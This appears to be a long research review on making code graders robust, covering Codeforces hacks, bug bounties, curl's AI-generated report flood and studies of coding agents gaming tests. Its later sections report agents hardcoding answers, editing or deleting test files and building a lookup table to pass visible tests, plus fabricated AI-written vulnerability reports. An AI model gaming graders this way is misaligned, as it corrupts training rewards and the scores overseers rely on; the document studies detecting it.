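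A contest can tolerate tests that wrongly pass one program in 200, because contestants find the gap in the tests only by accident and it barely affects the ranking. In training, rewarding a shortcut makes an agent use it more often, so even a gap that few contestants find can matter a great deal. The share of problems whose tests have a gap is therefore more useful to a developer than the share of programs that wrongly pass.

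Hort and Moonen also point out that other contestants had no chance to hack the solutions of AlphaCode, an early code-writing model that ranked in the top 54.3% in Codeforces contests. Its programs had to pass the site's tests, but no opponent could read the code and try to break it.

### The dispute over hacks during a round

Many contestants want Codeforces to end hacking during rounds. Um_nik (2024) argued for this in *Hacking (as a CF feature) does not fit modern competitive programming*, a post that received a net score of more than 1,000 votes. Pretests are now meant to be as strong as the final tests, so hackers depend on rounds in which the problem setters overlooked a popular wrong approach. In such a round, Um_nik wrote, each room contains 12 to 18 programs with the same error, and one contestant can collect 1,200 to 1,800 points for noticing it. Those points depend on the contestant's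 room assignment and have little to do with skill at solving problems.

Um_nik guessed that 99% of hacks during rounds come from cases like this, but admitted to having done no research. The Codehacks data could test part of the guess, since many similar inputs on one problem would suggest a shared mistake. Hort and Moonen did not group the hacks by similar input.

One experienced hacker replied to Um_nik that they had seen something different, and that most of their recent hacks had broken either strange, improvised programs or obviously slow ones. An easy problem might have four to six pretests, with only one of the maximum size, and that one might not catch every slow program. The hacker conceded that the 99% figure could still be right, because a few rounds with a widespread error would produce far more hacks than all the others.

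Another commenter missed the years when authors kept the pretests weak on purpose. Contestants then had to check their own work because passing the pretests meant little, and hackers looked for missed cases and slow algorithms. With strong pretests, the main targets left are standard data structures with known weaknesses. According to this commenter, one user runs scripts that make a few thousand such hacking attempts after each Division 3 contest. If so, much of the archive may repeat the same few tricks. The commenter would have liked to return to weaker pretests, but thought that contestants would blame the authors and that it might be better to drop hacks altogether. A former problem setter insisted that good authors could still prepare rounds with interesting hacks, and received 115 more downvotes than upvotes.

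Some replies defended hacks as a way to improve the tests. Um_nik answered that contestants have little reason to hack during a round, that some people hack afterwards for no reward, and that Codeforces already pays authors to write strong tests. A popular suggestion was to reward hackers with the site's "contribution" score, which measures service to the community and doesn't affect the rankings.

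Hacking also gives contestants a reason to open each other's code during the contest, and some misuse that access. In a separate post, djm03178 explained that people who distribute solutions during a round copy them from opponents, which hides who started the leak and can get the original author flagged for cheating. ink65536 made the same complaint about Telegram groups and asked Codeforces to block access to submitted code during contests. djm03178 also thought that the ban on text recognition disadvantages only honest hackers, because the software is now very accurate and nobody can tell who uses it.

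djm03178's solution was to give every rated round one to three hours of open hacking after the contest. Critics replied that this would keep some of the unfairness. Hackers could choose whom to attack, so a famous contestant would face more scrutiny than an unknown one, and people who wanted the best possible rank would have to spend those hours attacking everyone above them. Another commenter feared that anyone with an unusual solution would keep quiet about it until the period ended, at the expense of the discussions that follow each round.

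Other major contests do not have hacking, which Hort and Moonen describe as a feature that sets Codeforces apart from other online judges. Scoring at the ICPC's Central European regional contest (CERC) counts the time taken for each solved problem plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejected attempt (*General rules*, 2025). Teams there cannot hack rivals' programs, so only the judges' tests check submissions, as at AtCoder.

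Most of the objections are about ranking people fairly. An AI developer who uses challengers to find errors in a grader doesn't need to rank anyone. If 15 programs pass because of the same gap in the tests, finding that gap is valuable no matter who does it, and the developer can pay for it once. The repeated attacks on standard data structures are a more serious concern, because they show that challengers who earn the same for every success will keep using a method that works.

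### How a bug bounty pays

Software companies buy similar work through bug bounties, usually without a reference solution that can settle a claim. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Google. The company runs separate programs for products such as Chrome and Android, and each publishes its rules and a table of maximum rewards, which depend on the type of flaw and the importance of the affected system. Outside researchers search for flaws and send in reports.

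Google's engineers then triage each report, deciding whether the problem is real and how serious it is. They pass real problems to the product teams, identify reports with the same underlying cause, and set the payment. They may pay more for a well-written report, or less for a flaw that is hard to exploit. Most reports don't lead to any bug. In 2023, Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries.

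Bounty programs usually pay only the first person to report a bug. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that 30–40% of submissions are duplicates and that a researcher may spend weeks on a bug and earn nothing. To see how this happens, suppose each researcher has an independent 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, the reward is $500, and everyone who finds it is equally likely to be first.

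| Researchers searching | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Expected reward for each researcher | Duplicates as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $100 | 0% |
| 5 | 67% | $67 | 33% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | $10 | 90% |

The company benefits from a larger crowd until someone is almost certain to find the flaw. As the crowd grows, each researcher earns less and the company's engineers have to read more duplicates. The 2022 paper cites Maillart and colleagues for evidence that crowds find more bugs and that researchers move quickly to new programs in search of easier bugs and higher payments. It reports more than $62 million in payments and 450,000 registered hackers on HackerOne, which hosts bounty programs for others, an average of less than $140 per registered hacker.

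Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* reports on an MIT study of 61 HackerOne programs over 23 months and Facebook's program over 45 months. A small group of participants found the most bugs and the best ones. This is compatible with the finding that crowds help, because a company may need to attract many people to find the few who are good at searching its software.

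Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses three proposals for keeping those few researchers. A company could restrict the program to researchers it invites, pay them more for each successive valid submission so that they don't leave when the easy bugs run out, or give them grants even if they find nothing. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, objects that this is little different from hiring consultants to inspect the code, and that newcomers can't earn an invitation without a chance to build a reputation. Someone can also take a grant without searching carefully, the problem that led Truebit's designers to reject flat fees. A company that gives grants relies on the researcher's reputation to prevent this.

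### What a higher reward buys

In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for reporting flaws in its most important systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. It left the rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the bugs Google received in the 18 months before the change with those it received in the six months after. They counted each underlying problem once and left out bugs from special events and grants.

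| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before | Bugs per month, after | Average payment, before | Average payment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

Google's average payment per bug rose by 177%, but the number of bugs rose by only 37%. These averages imply that its monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the entire increase in bugs, each additional bug cost about $11,500, including the higher payments for bugs Google would have received anyway.

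The response was much stronger for Tier 0 bugs. Google received about one every three months before the change and more than three a month after it. Economists measure such responses by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. Wang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.2 for all bugs and 7.2 for Tier 0 bugs. The Tier 0 estimate is based on only about 26 bugs and has a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 32.4, but even the lower end is far above the estimate for all bugs.

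The evidence that the rewards caused these changes is also stronger for Tier 0. Wang and colleagues looked for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found a statistically significant one for Tier 0 bugs, but not for the total. When they removed bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own program that October, the rise in the total disappeared but the rise in the most valuable bugs remained. Two Google programs whose rewards stayed the same showed no significant change.

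The number of new researchers per month stayed about the same, but a small group of them was unusually productive. Returning researchers also found more of the valuable bugs, and the share of bugs from Tier 2, the second-lowest tier, fell by half. Wang and colleagues suggest that many participants find bugs by chance while using Google's products and care little about the exact reward, while professionals pursue higher rewards.

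A developer who wants outsiders to attack a grader therefore has reason to offer large rewards for the few exploits that could do the most damage, rather than raise all rewards. For example, a method that fools the graders of thousands of training tasks deserves a far larger reward than a missing test in one of them.

### False reports at curl

Codeforces can judge a hack in moments, but a person has to read a bug report. The recent history of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on phones, cars and most other connected devices, shows how much this matters. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes that history in a series of blog posts leading up to *The pressure* (2026).

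curl started its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000. For several years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people began sending in reports that AI models had written and that nobody had checked. In a talk that Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, covered, Stenberg described a report from May 2025 that came with a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. The function it blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugging output was fake. Stenberg wasted far too much time on it.

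The rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg believes this is why reporters called every flaw critical. They risked almost nothing by filing a false report. The curl team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. The team also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne.

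Contests discourage bad challenges by deducting points, and many people urged curl to discourage bad reports by charging a fee. One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and returning $20 if the bug was real. A reporter would gain or lose $10 each time, and so would profit only by being right more than half the time. Stenberg rejected fees because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings would not pay. A Codeforces penalty is much easier to impose, since the site only has to subtract 50 points from a score.

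Ending the bounty had mixed results. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that it might not make much difference. Later that month, reports had fallen sharply, but curl had moved its reporting to GitHub when it stopped paying, so either change could explain the drop. In HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Node, had no comparable rise in reports. Someone at Stenberg's talk described a 600% increase at a project that had never paid for reports. Money may have worsened the problem at curl, but it can't fully explain it.

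In March, curl returned to HackerOne because GitHub's system lacked features it needed, but the project still offered no money for reports. The reports then became better and more frequent. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to about 15–16%, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI. By May, reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026 mentions 18 new reports in 24 hours, as many as curl received in two months in 2024.

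In some ways, this surge was harder work than the false reports. If the number of reports doubles and the confirmed share rises from 5% to 15%, the team has six times as many real vulnerabilities. For each one, it has to assess the severity, write a fix, find out when the bug entered the code and publish an explanation. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on this and worried about the team's health.

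curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The flaws had not run out, however. The release planned for 14 October was due to repair 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough for curl to bring the date forward.

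The calculations about paid challengers in the previous section assumed that searching for flaws took a lot of work. At curl, AI tools made it so easy that people did it without payment, and the limit became the time maintainers had to review the reports. Codeforces avoided this problem across a million hacking attempts. Its validator rejected more than 150,000 invalid inputs without a person reading them, so a script that submits thousands of bad hacks wastes only computer time.

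### Bounties on graders

Wang and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have started bounty programs for AI in the last several years. A bounty on a grader would pay for work that the grader scores wrongly, and the cost of the program would depend on what counts as proof of a wrong score.

For the date-sorting task, a challenger could submit a list of dates along with a program that gets full marks but sorts those dates wrongly. A script could check the claim within seconds, as Codeforces checks a hack. After repairing the grader, the developer could also handle many duplicate reports automatically by rerunning the other exploits in the queue. Any that no longer work probably relied on the same weakness, and the first person to report that weakness would get the reward.

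Claimed errors in benchmark questions are harder to judge. A chemist has to check any claim that the official answer to a chemistry question is wrong, and a model can write a hundred plausible claims like this in a few minutes. The organiser would have the same problem as curl, and would need to limit claims per person or require a deposit.

Training environments in which an agent can edit files and run commands allow a simpler rule. The developer could pay a bounty for any submission that gets full marks without changing the faulty date-sorting function. An honest repair has to change the function, so a script can confirm the exploit by comparing the function before and after, without a reference solution. The rule would miss an agent that changes the function to return memorised answers. In that case, the challenger would still have to supply an input on which the program fails.

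## Experiments with models that write counterexamples

A training run can produce hundreds of thousands of programs, far more than human challengers could read. A language model could challenge them instead if it can read a program and find a valid input that makes the program fail. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this for Codeforces problems.

### How CodeHacker attacks a program

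The agent gets the problem statement and a contestant's program, and proposes inputs. An input is a valid hack only if it meets three conditions:

1. The validator accepts it.
2. The reference solution passes on it.
3. The target program fails on it, by giving a wrong answer, crashing, or using too much time or memory.

As on Codeforces, the right answer always comes from the reference solution, not the agent. An agent that misreads the problem therefore wastes an attempt but can't make a correct program look wrong.

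A faulty validator or checker would undermine these conditions, so CodeHacker's first phase attacks both. A model writes a validator, then looks for an illegal input that the validator accepts and an unusual legal input that it rejects. If either attack works, the model rewrites the validator to handle the case. The loop stops after a set number of failed attacks in a row. The model tests the checker the same way, using wrong outputs that look right and correct outputs that differ from the reference answer.

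Shi and colleagues found both kinds of error in the validators of CodeContests+, a public collection of contest problems. One validator rejected the value 0, which the problem allowed, so no test could include it. Another accepted about 2 million friendships in a social network, though the problem's limit was 100,000. A correct program could run out of time on an input that large.

Repairing a checker is riskier, because a model that is wrong about the correct output could make the checker worse. The agent therefore uses only very small inputs for this step and writes out its reasoning, and a second model reviews the result. Human experts stepped in for less than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems where checking an input or output is itself difficult. For example, a validator may have to confirm that a network contains a route visiting every point exactly once. The experts did not help with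 the hacks. Shi and colleagues also reviewed every validator and checker that the agent had changed, so the method required human work beyond those cases.

In the second phase, the agent studies the target program. It can run the program on small inputs to test a suspicion, and it can use Python to calculate, for instance, whether a number would grow too large for the program to store. It then has three ways of generating tests:

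- Stress tests use the largest sizes and most extreme shapes that the problem allows.
- Model-written tests aim at a particular flaw that the agent suspects.
- Anti-hash tests target programs that compare texts by short numerical codes instead of letter by letter. The agent looks for two different texts with the same code. If there are about 4 billion possible codes, roughly 75,000 random texts give an even chance of finding such a pair.

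For the model-written tests, the agent writes a short program that prints the input, because a list of 100,000 numbers would be too long to write out directly.

### How much the hacks improved the tests

Shi and colleagues compared several sets of tests on 2,000 problems, half of which needed a checker. They took programs that Codeforces had judged wrong and measured what share of them each set rejected. The false-accept rate is 100% minus that share.

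| Tests | Wrong programs rejected (ordinary problems) | False-accept rate (ordinary problems) | False-accept rate (problems with a checker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 76.3% | 23.7% | 22.3% |
| HardTests | 79.2% | 20.8% | 24.6% |
| TACO | 83.7% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 85.7% | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| CodeContests+ with hacks | 96.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% |

These rates are the share of wrong programs that pass, which can differ greatly from the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a model in training makes 1,000 attempts and only 100 are correct. With the CodeContests+ tests, about 129 of the 900 wrong programs and 96 of the correct ones would pass, so more than half of the rewards would go to wrong programs. With the hacks added, 33 wrong programs would pass, and they would receive about a quarter of the rewards. The calculation assumes that the model makes the same kinds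 of mistakes as human contestants.

The 96.3% rejection rate may be somewhat inflated. The agent aimed its hacks at wrong programs that had passed the existing tests, and the rate is measured on programs from the same collection. New wrong programs could have flaws that none of these hacks expose.

Stronger tests can also reject correct programs. On ordinary problems, adding the hacks lowered the share of accepted Codeforces solutions that passed only slightly, from 96.0% to 95.9%. Shi and colleagues attribute such drops to hidden bugs in the accepted solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports more widespread side effects. Its generated tests cut the average false-accept rate from 8.27% to 2.11%, but they also failed some supposedly correct solutions on 134 of 257 problems. Most problems lost only a few such solutions. When many similar solutions fail together,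 they may share a bug, or the new test may have changed the problem's requirements.

CodeHacker's success rate depended much more on the underlying model's ability to reason than on feedback between rounds or the step that analyses the program. The targets were wrong programs that had passed a weaker set of tests, and the agent had up to five rounds to refine an attack. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of them when it could reason at length before answering, and 23.8% when it could not. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%. Removing the feedback reduced GPT-5-Mini's rate to 46.6%, and removing the analysis step reduced it to 49.9%.

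The experiment targeted only programs known to be wrong. In real use, a challenger would also use computing time on correct programs, although the validator and reference solution would prevent false alarms.

Shi and colleagues also regraded programs written by models, and scores fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its accepted programs were wrong. Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, went from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its accepted programs were wrong. Gaps in the tests therefore accounted for a larger share of the weaker model's score. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5-Mini swapped ranks, but only 0.2 points separated them both before and after, so the swap is weak evidence that one is more reliable.

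### Bad tests that rejected wrong programs by accident

When Shi and colleagues repaired the validator and removed invalid tests, the share of wrong programs rejected fell from 82.2% to 82.1% on problems with a checker. They call this a masking effect.

In the invented contest problem from the opening section, Petra's program gave the wrong answer when all the numbers were negative. Suppose it also crashed on one-number lists, which the rules did not allow. A test set containing such a list would reject her program, and anyone looking at the results would think the tests had caught her mistake with negative numbers. Once the organisers removed the illegal list, her program would pass, revealing that no test used only negative numbers.

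The effect was small here because 99.7% of the inputs in CodeContests+ were already valid. In the original CodeContests, only 71.4% were valid, so the masking could be much larger. A developer who cleans up an old test set should expect the false-accept rate to rise at first, and should add new tests before using the set to train a model. In this experiment, repairing the checker raised the rejection rate to 84.0%, and adding the hacks raised it to 96.0%.

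### Is it harder to find a flaw than to solve the problem?

In early 2025, models were much worse at finding counterexamples to wrong programs than at solving problems. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs from recent Codeforces contests. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for less than 9% of them in the main tests, although it could solve about 48% of the problems, judging by its contest rating. When the model could also read a correct solution, its success rate rose only from 8.6% to 9.3%.

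The targets were unusually difficult. Sinha and colleagues prioritized programs that had passed all the official tests before a person hacked them, and they dropped any that random inputs could break. They also removed 21 programs with deliberate errors that appeared only when the input contained one unlikely number. They suspect that the programmers planted these errors as bait for hackers. Codeforces bans hacking deliberately faulty programs to prevent this abuse.

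Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) used a broader sample in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* Their benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 problems and 200 wrong programs for each. In one task, the model reads a wrong program and has one attempt to write an input that breaks it. Qwen3-32B had the highest success rate among the models, 43.8%, while two experienced contestants averaged 93.3% on a sample of 20 problems. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 52.2% of programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that were too slow.

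In the other task, the model sees only the problem and writes general tests. One test from Qwen3-32B exposed 50.8% of the wrong programs on average, more than the model exposed when it could read the code. The human experts exposed 56.2% without the code and 93.3% with it. The two tasks used different samples of programs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people gained a lot from reading the code and the models gained little or nothing. With 20 general tests, Qwen3-32B exposed 95.7% of the faults, close to the experts' 97.2%. A developer could therefore start with a batch of general tests, which take little compute, and save targeted attacks for the programs that pass them.

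The same model, Qwen3-32B, did worse in CodeHacker, where every target had already passed a set of tests. It broke only 23.6% of them, even with several rounds. Success rates from different benchmarks therefore depend as much on the targets as on the models.

With that caution, the gap between how well models solve problems and how well they find flaws seems to have narrowed. In REFUTE, the best model's success rate at finding flaws was less than a fifth of its estimated rate of solving problems. A year later, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 83.3% of problems in Shi and colleagues' evaluation and broke 64.8% of the targets. Models that solve about the same number of problems can still differ at finding flaws. Gemini 3.0 Flash roughly matched GPT-5-Mini at solving but broke 35.7% of the targets, while GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, which can probably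 do at least this well.

A counterexample that helps a grader may not help the solver much. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a judging agent called Arbiter reviewed programs for 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, and two other models tried to repair the programs. Giving those models a program that generates counterexamples, in addition to a verdict and a diagnosis, did not consistently improve their repairs. If this holds more widely, a developer could keep hacks secret and use them as hidden tests without making honest repairs much harder.

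### Stronger tests for software repair

SWE-bench applies automatic grading to ordinary software work. An agent receives a project's code and an issue (a bug report or change request) and writes a patch, which hidden tests then grade. The developers designed these tests to check their own fix rather than every patch an agent might write. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks that people have screened.

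*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these tests in two stages. A model first wrote tests for code that the reference patch affected but the old tests never ran. It then wrote mutants, which are plausible but wrong versions of the reference patch, and added tests to reject any that passed. It also looked for correct variants that failed and loosened the tests that rejected them.

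The new tests overturned 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent to fifth place. In one task, the code had to pass a password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password was stored as a number.

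Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that were too strict because they depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 patches. Without the 53 tasks, the added tests still overturn 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, so the main finding does not depend on those repairs.

It is often hard to tell whether a patch that behaves differently from the reference is wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit called PatchDiff, which compared 877 accepted patches with the developers' fixes. Generated tests found suspicious differences in 260 of them. The auditors inspected 77 of these patches, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. A contest problem specifies the correct output for every legal input, but a bug report usually describes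 one symptom and leaves many other cases unspecified.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used a stricter standard on SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training. They counted an accepted patch as wrong only if two models judged it wrong and a script confirmed that it changed behaviour shared by the original code and the reference patch. By this rule, 26.1% of 1,854 accepted patches were wrong. The rule misses incomplete fixes, so the true share could be higher. But when two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

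Zhang and colleagues then turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests. The tests caught only a quarter of the incorrect patches in a sample of accepted patches from later training runs, partly because they covered 143 of 512 tasks. A counterexample to one patch may also miss a different mistake in another, as Oleg's hack missed Petra's remaining error.

The original tests could also be too strict. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests Zhang and colleagues judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes. In one case, the issue called for a warning without giving its wording, but the hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. Adding more tests can't correct this, because a patch still has to pass the old ones. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) relaxes such requirements and regrades patches that had failed. On the tasks it flagged as too strict, 90% of failing patches failed only the tests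 for the requested change, compared with 51% on tasks that neither of its judges flagged.

Models still often write tests that accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) scores model-written tests against many correct and incorrect patches for each of 619 tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the best setup wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch in 59.3% of tasks. In only 9.2% of tasks, its tests both accepted every correct patch in the sample and rejected every wrong one. This second standard is demanding, since a single misjudged patch counts as failure, and the labels come from the benchmarks' own imperfect tests.

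### The need for a reference, and attacks on the grader

CodeHacker needs a reference solution and SWE-ABS needs a reference patch. In a REFUTE experiment without a reference, Sinha and colleagues asked models to write their own slow but simple solution and search for inputs on which its output differed from the target's. In about 30% of cases, the search ended with a false counterexample because the model's own solution was wrong. These were early-2025 models, and newer ones should make fewer such mistakes.

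*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also has a model write the reference. The system uses the same three kinds of attack as CodeHacker and checks the reference against the sample answers in the problem statement before using it. With GPT-5.4, the whole system solved 82.4% of CodeContests problems, compared with 40.0% for a single attempt by the model alone. Much of that gain may come from better planning and repair, so it doesn't show how reliable the hacks are. The system would also miss an error if the solver and the reference were based on the same misreading of the problem, as with the two programs in Codeforces Round 1048.

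Even a perfect reference solution doesn't protect the grader from interference, such as an agent changing the test file. Wu and colleagues describe an early case from research on automatic program repair, where the program being repaired was the one that runs code written in the PHP language. The grading setup used the patched version to help judge its own tests. Adding more tests would not have fixed this, and the grader would have needed a separate, unmodified copy of PHP to judge them.

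## Experiments on whether hidden tests catch agents that game graders

Since memorised answers help only on the visible tests, a developer could look for gaming by comparing an agent's scores on the visible and hidden tests. This comparison gave very different results on two benchmarks. In one, the hidden tests revealed almost nothing that a judging model had not already found by reading the code. In the other, one popular agent passed nearly all the visible tests but failed about half of the hidden ones.

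### Hidden tests from the same pool

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of contest problems, and made cheating easy. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, the visible tests with their expected answers, and the script that ran them. It could read or change any of these files. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10, without telling the agents.

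They counted hardcoded answers and changes to the test files as gaming. They put heuristic solutions in a separate category, because an agent may offer one as its best attempt. One heuristic solution tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones.

| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 clear problems: honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
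| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hardcoded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| 9 ambiguous problems: hardcoded answers | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Heuristic solution | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The nine ambiguous problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. In one problem, any pair (A, 1) was correct for the input 1, but the grader accepted only (20250126, 1). An agent could hardly pass without copying that answer. The agents gamed the grader in 9 of 27 attempts at the ambiguous problems, compared with 5 of 435 at the clear ones. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference suggests that rejecting valid answers encourages gaming.

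On the clear problems, nine submissions passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden test. Two contained hardcoded answers and three were heuristic solutions. The other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, so almost half of the nine were false positives.

The hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Of the six heuristic solutions by Claude Code that passed the visible tests, three also passed the hidden tests because the pool had too few cases that would expose them. Two other Claude Code programs contained hardcoded answers but failed even the visible tests, so a check limited to passing programs would have missed them. Gemini CLI once edited the test script although its solution was correct. A simple check for changed files caught the edit, which no hidden test could have revealed.

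GPT-5 did better as a judge that read each problem and the final program. On the clear problems, it raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases. On the ambiguous problems, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases. Both misses involved a problem with a wrong test, and the judge had not seen that test. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added little and left them out of a wider comparison that included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. That comparison showed no clear trend in gaming over time.

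The judge's record is based on only 12 confirmed cases. People reviewed the submissions that at least one detector flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so a trick that fooled every detector would probably not have counted as a miss.

### Hidden tests that combine features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 much larger tasks. They ranged from a program that reads the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, with one of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, one visible test joins two tables, another groups rows and a third filters the groups, while a hidden test does all three in a single query.

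Zhao and colleagues measure gaming by the gap between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 53% of the hidden ones has a gap of 45 percentage points.

An outer program repeatedly prompted the agents for improvements and selected which version to develop further. Visible scores came close to 100% in most settings. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three search methods Zhao and colleagues tried.

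Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

In one run on the C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the stored output instead of compiling it. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program chose the table because it compared only visible scores.

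### Why the two results differ

EvilGenie draws its hidden tests at random from the same pool as its visible ones. The hidden tests can detect a program that has been fitted to particular tests, the same problem that the mathematics of test reuse addresses. But a shortcut that works on most tests in the pool will usually pass both sets.

If a shortcut gives a wrong answer on 5% of the tests in a pool, the chance that it passes ten hidden tests from that pool is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the same shortcut fails half the tests of a different kind, the chance that it passes ten of those is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A program that only memorises answers fails in both cases, so the choice of hidden tests matters most for programs that are partly right.

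For the date-sorting task, tests from the same pool would be more lists of ordinary dates. A different kind of test might combine leap days, repeated dates and two date formats in one list.

A database also has many parts that must work together, so combined tests have more faults to find than they would in a short contest solution. Gaming was so rare on the clear contest problems that even perfect hidden tests would have caught only a few cases.

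### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming. They argue that the specification requires the features to work together, so a program that meets it would pass both sets of tests. A gap therefore shows that the program has errors, but an agent that isn't gaming the tests can also write a program with errors. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. It passes 95% of the single-feature tests but only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of tests that combine four features, which is a gap of 14 points without any gaming.

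Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. A more common fault was that each feature worked alone but couldn't share information with the others. Because of this fault, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers describe the failure as unintended by the agent.

Weaker models had larger gaps, which also suggests that much of the gap comes from unfinished work. All the models could pass the single-feature tests, but the weaker ones were worse at building a whole system.

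In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could apparently do the work when the visible tests checked for it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. On those tasks, the agents probably could not make the features work together even when they saw tests for it.

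Opus 4.6 built one compiler outside the benchmark, under human supervision, using a standard collection of test programs instead of SpecBench's visible tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures came from accepting invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, which the standard collection never tests. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check for this, so a compiler that handled every valid program correctly but rejected no invalid ones could have a gap of 20 points. Zhao and colleagues call the result reward hacking, but it looks more like the compiler missed a requirement that nobody had tested.

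A small gap can also mislead. Some compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they did not work at all and failed both sets of tests.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that the gap measures only a difference in test outcomes, whereas other methods observe hardcoding or tampering directly. *FrogNano* (2026) distinguishes between trying to game a grader and succeeding. An agent that weakens a test has tried to game the grader, but the attempt fails if the grader restores the original file before running it.

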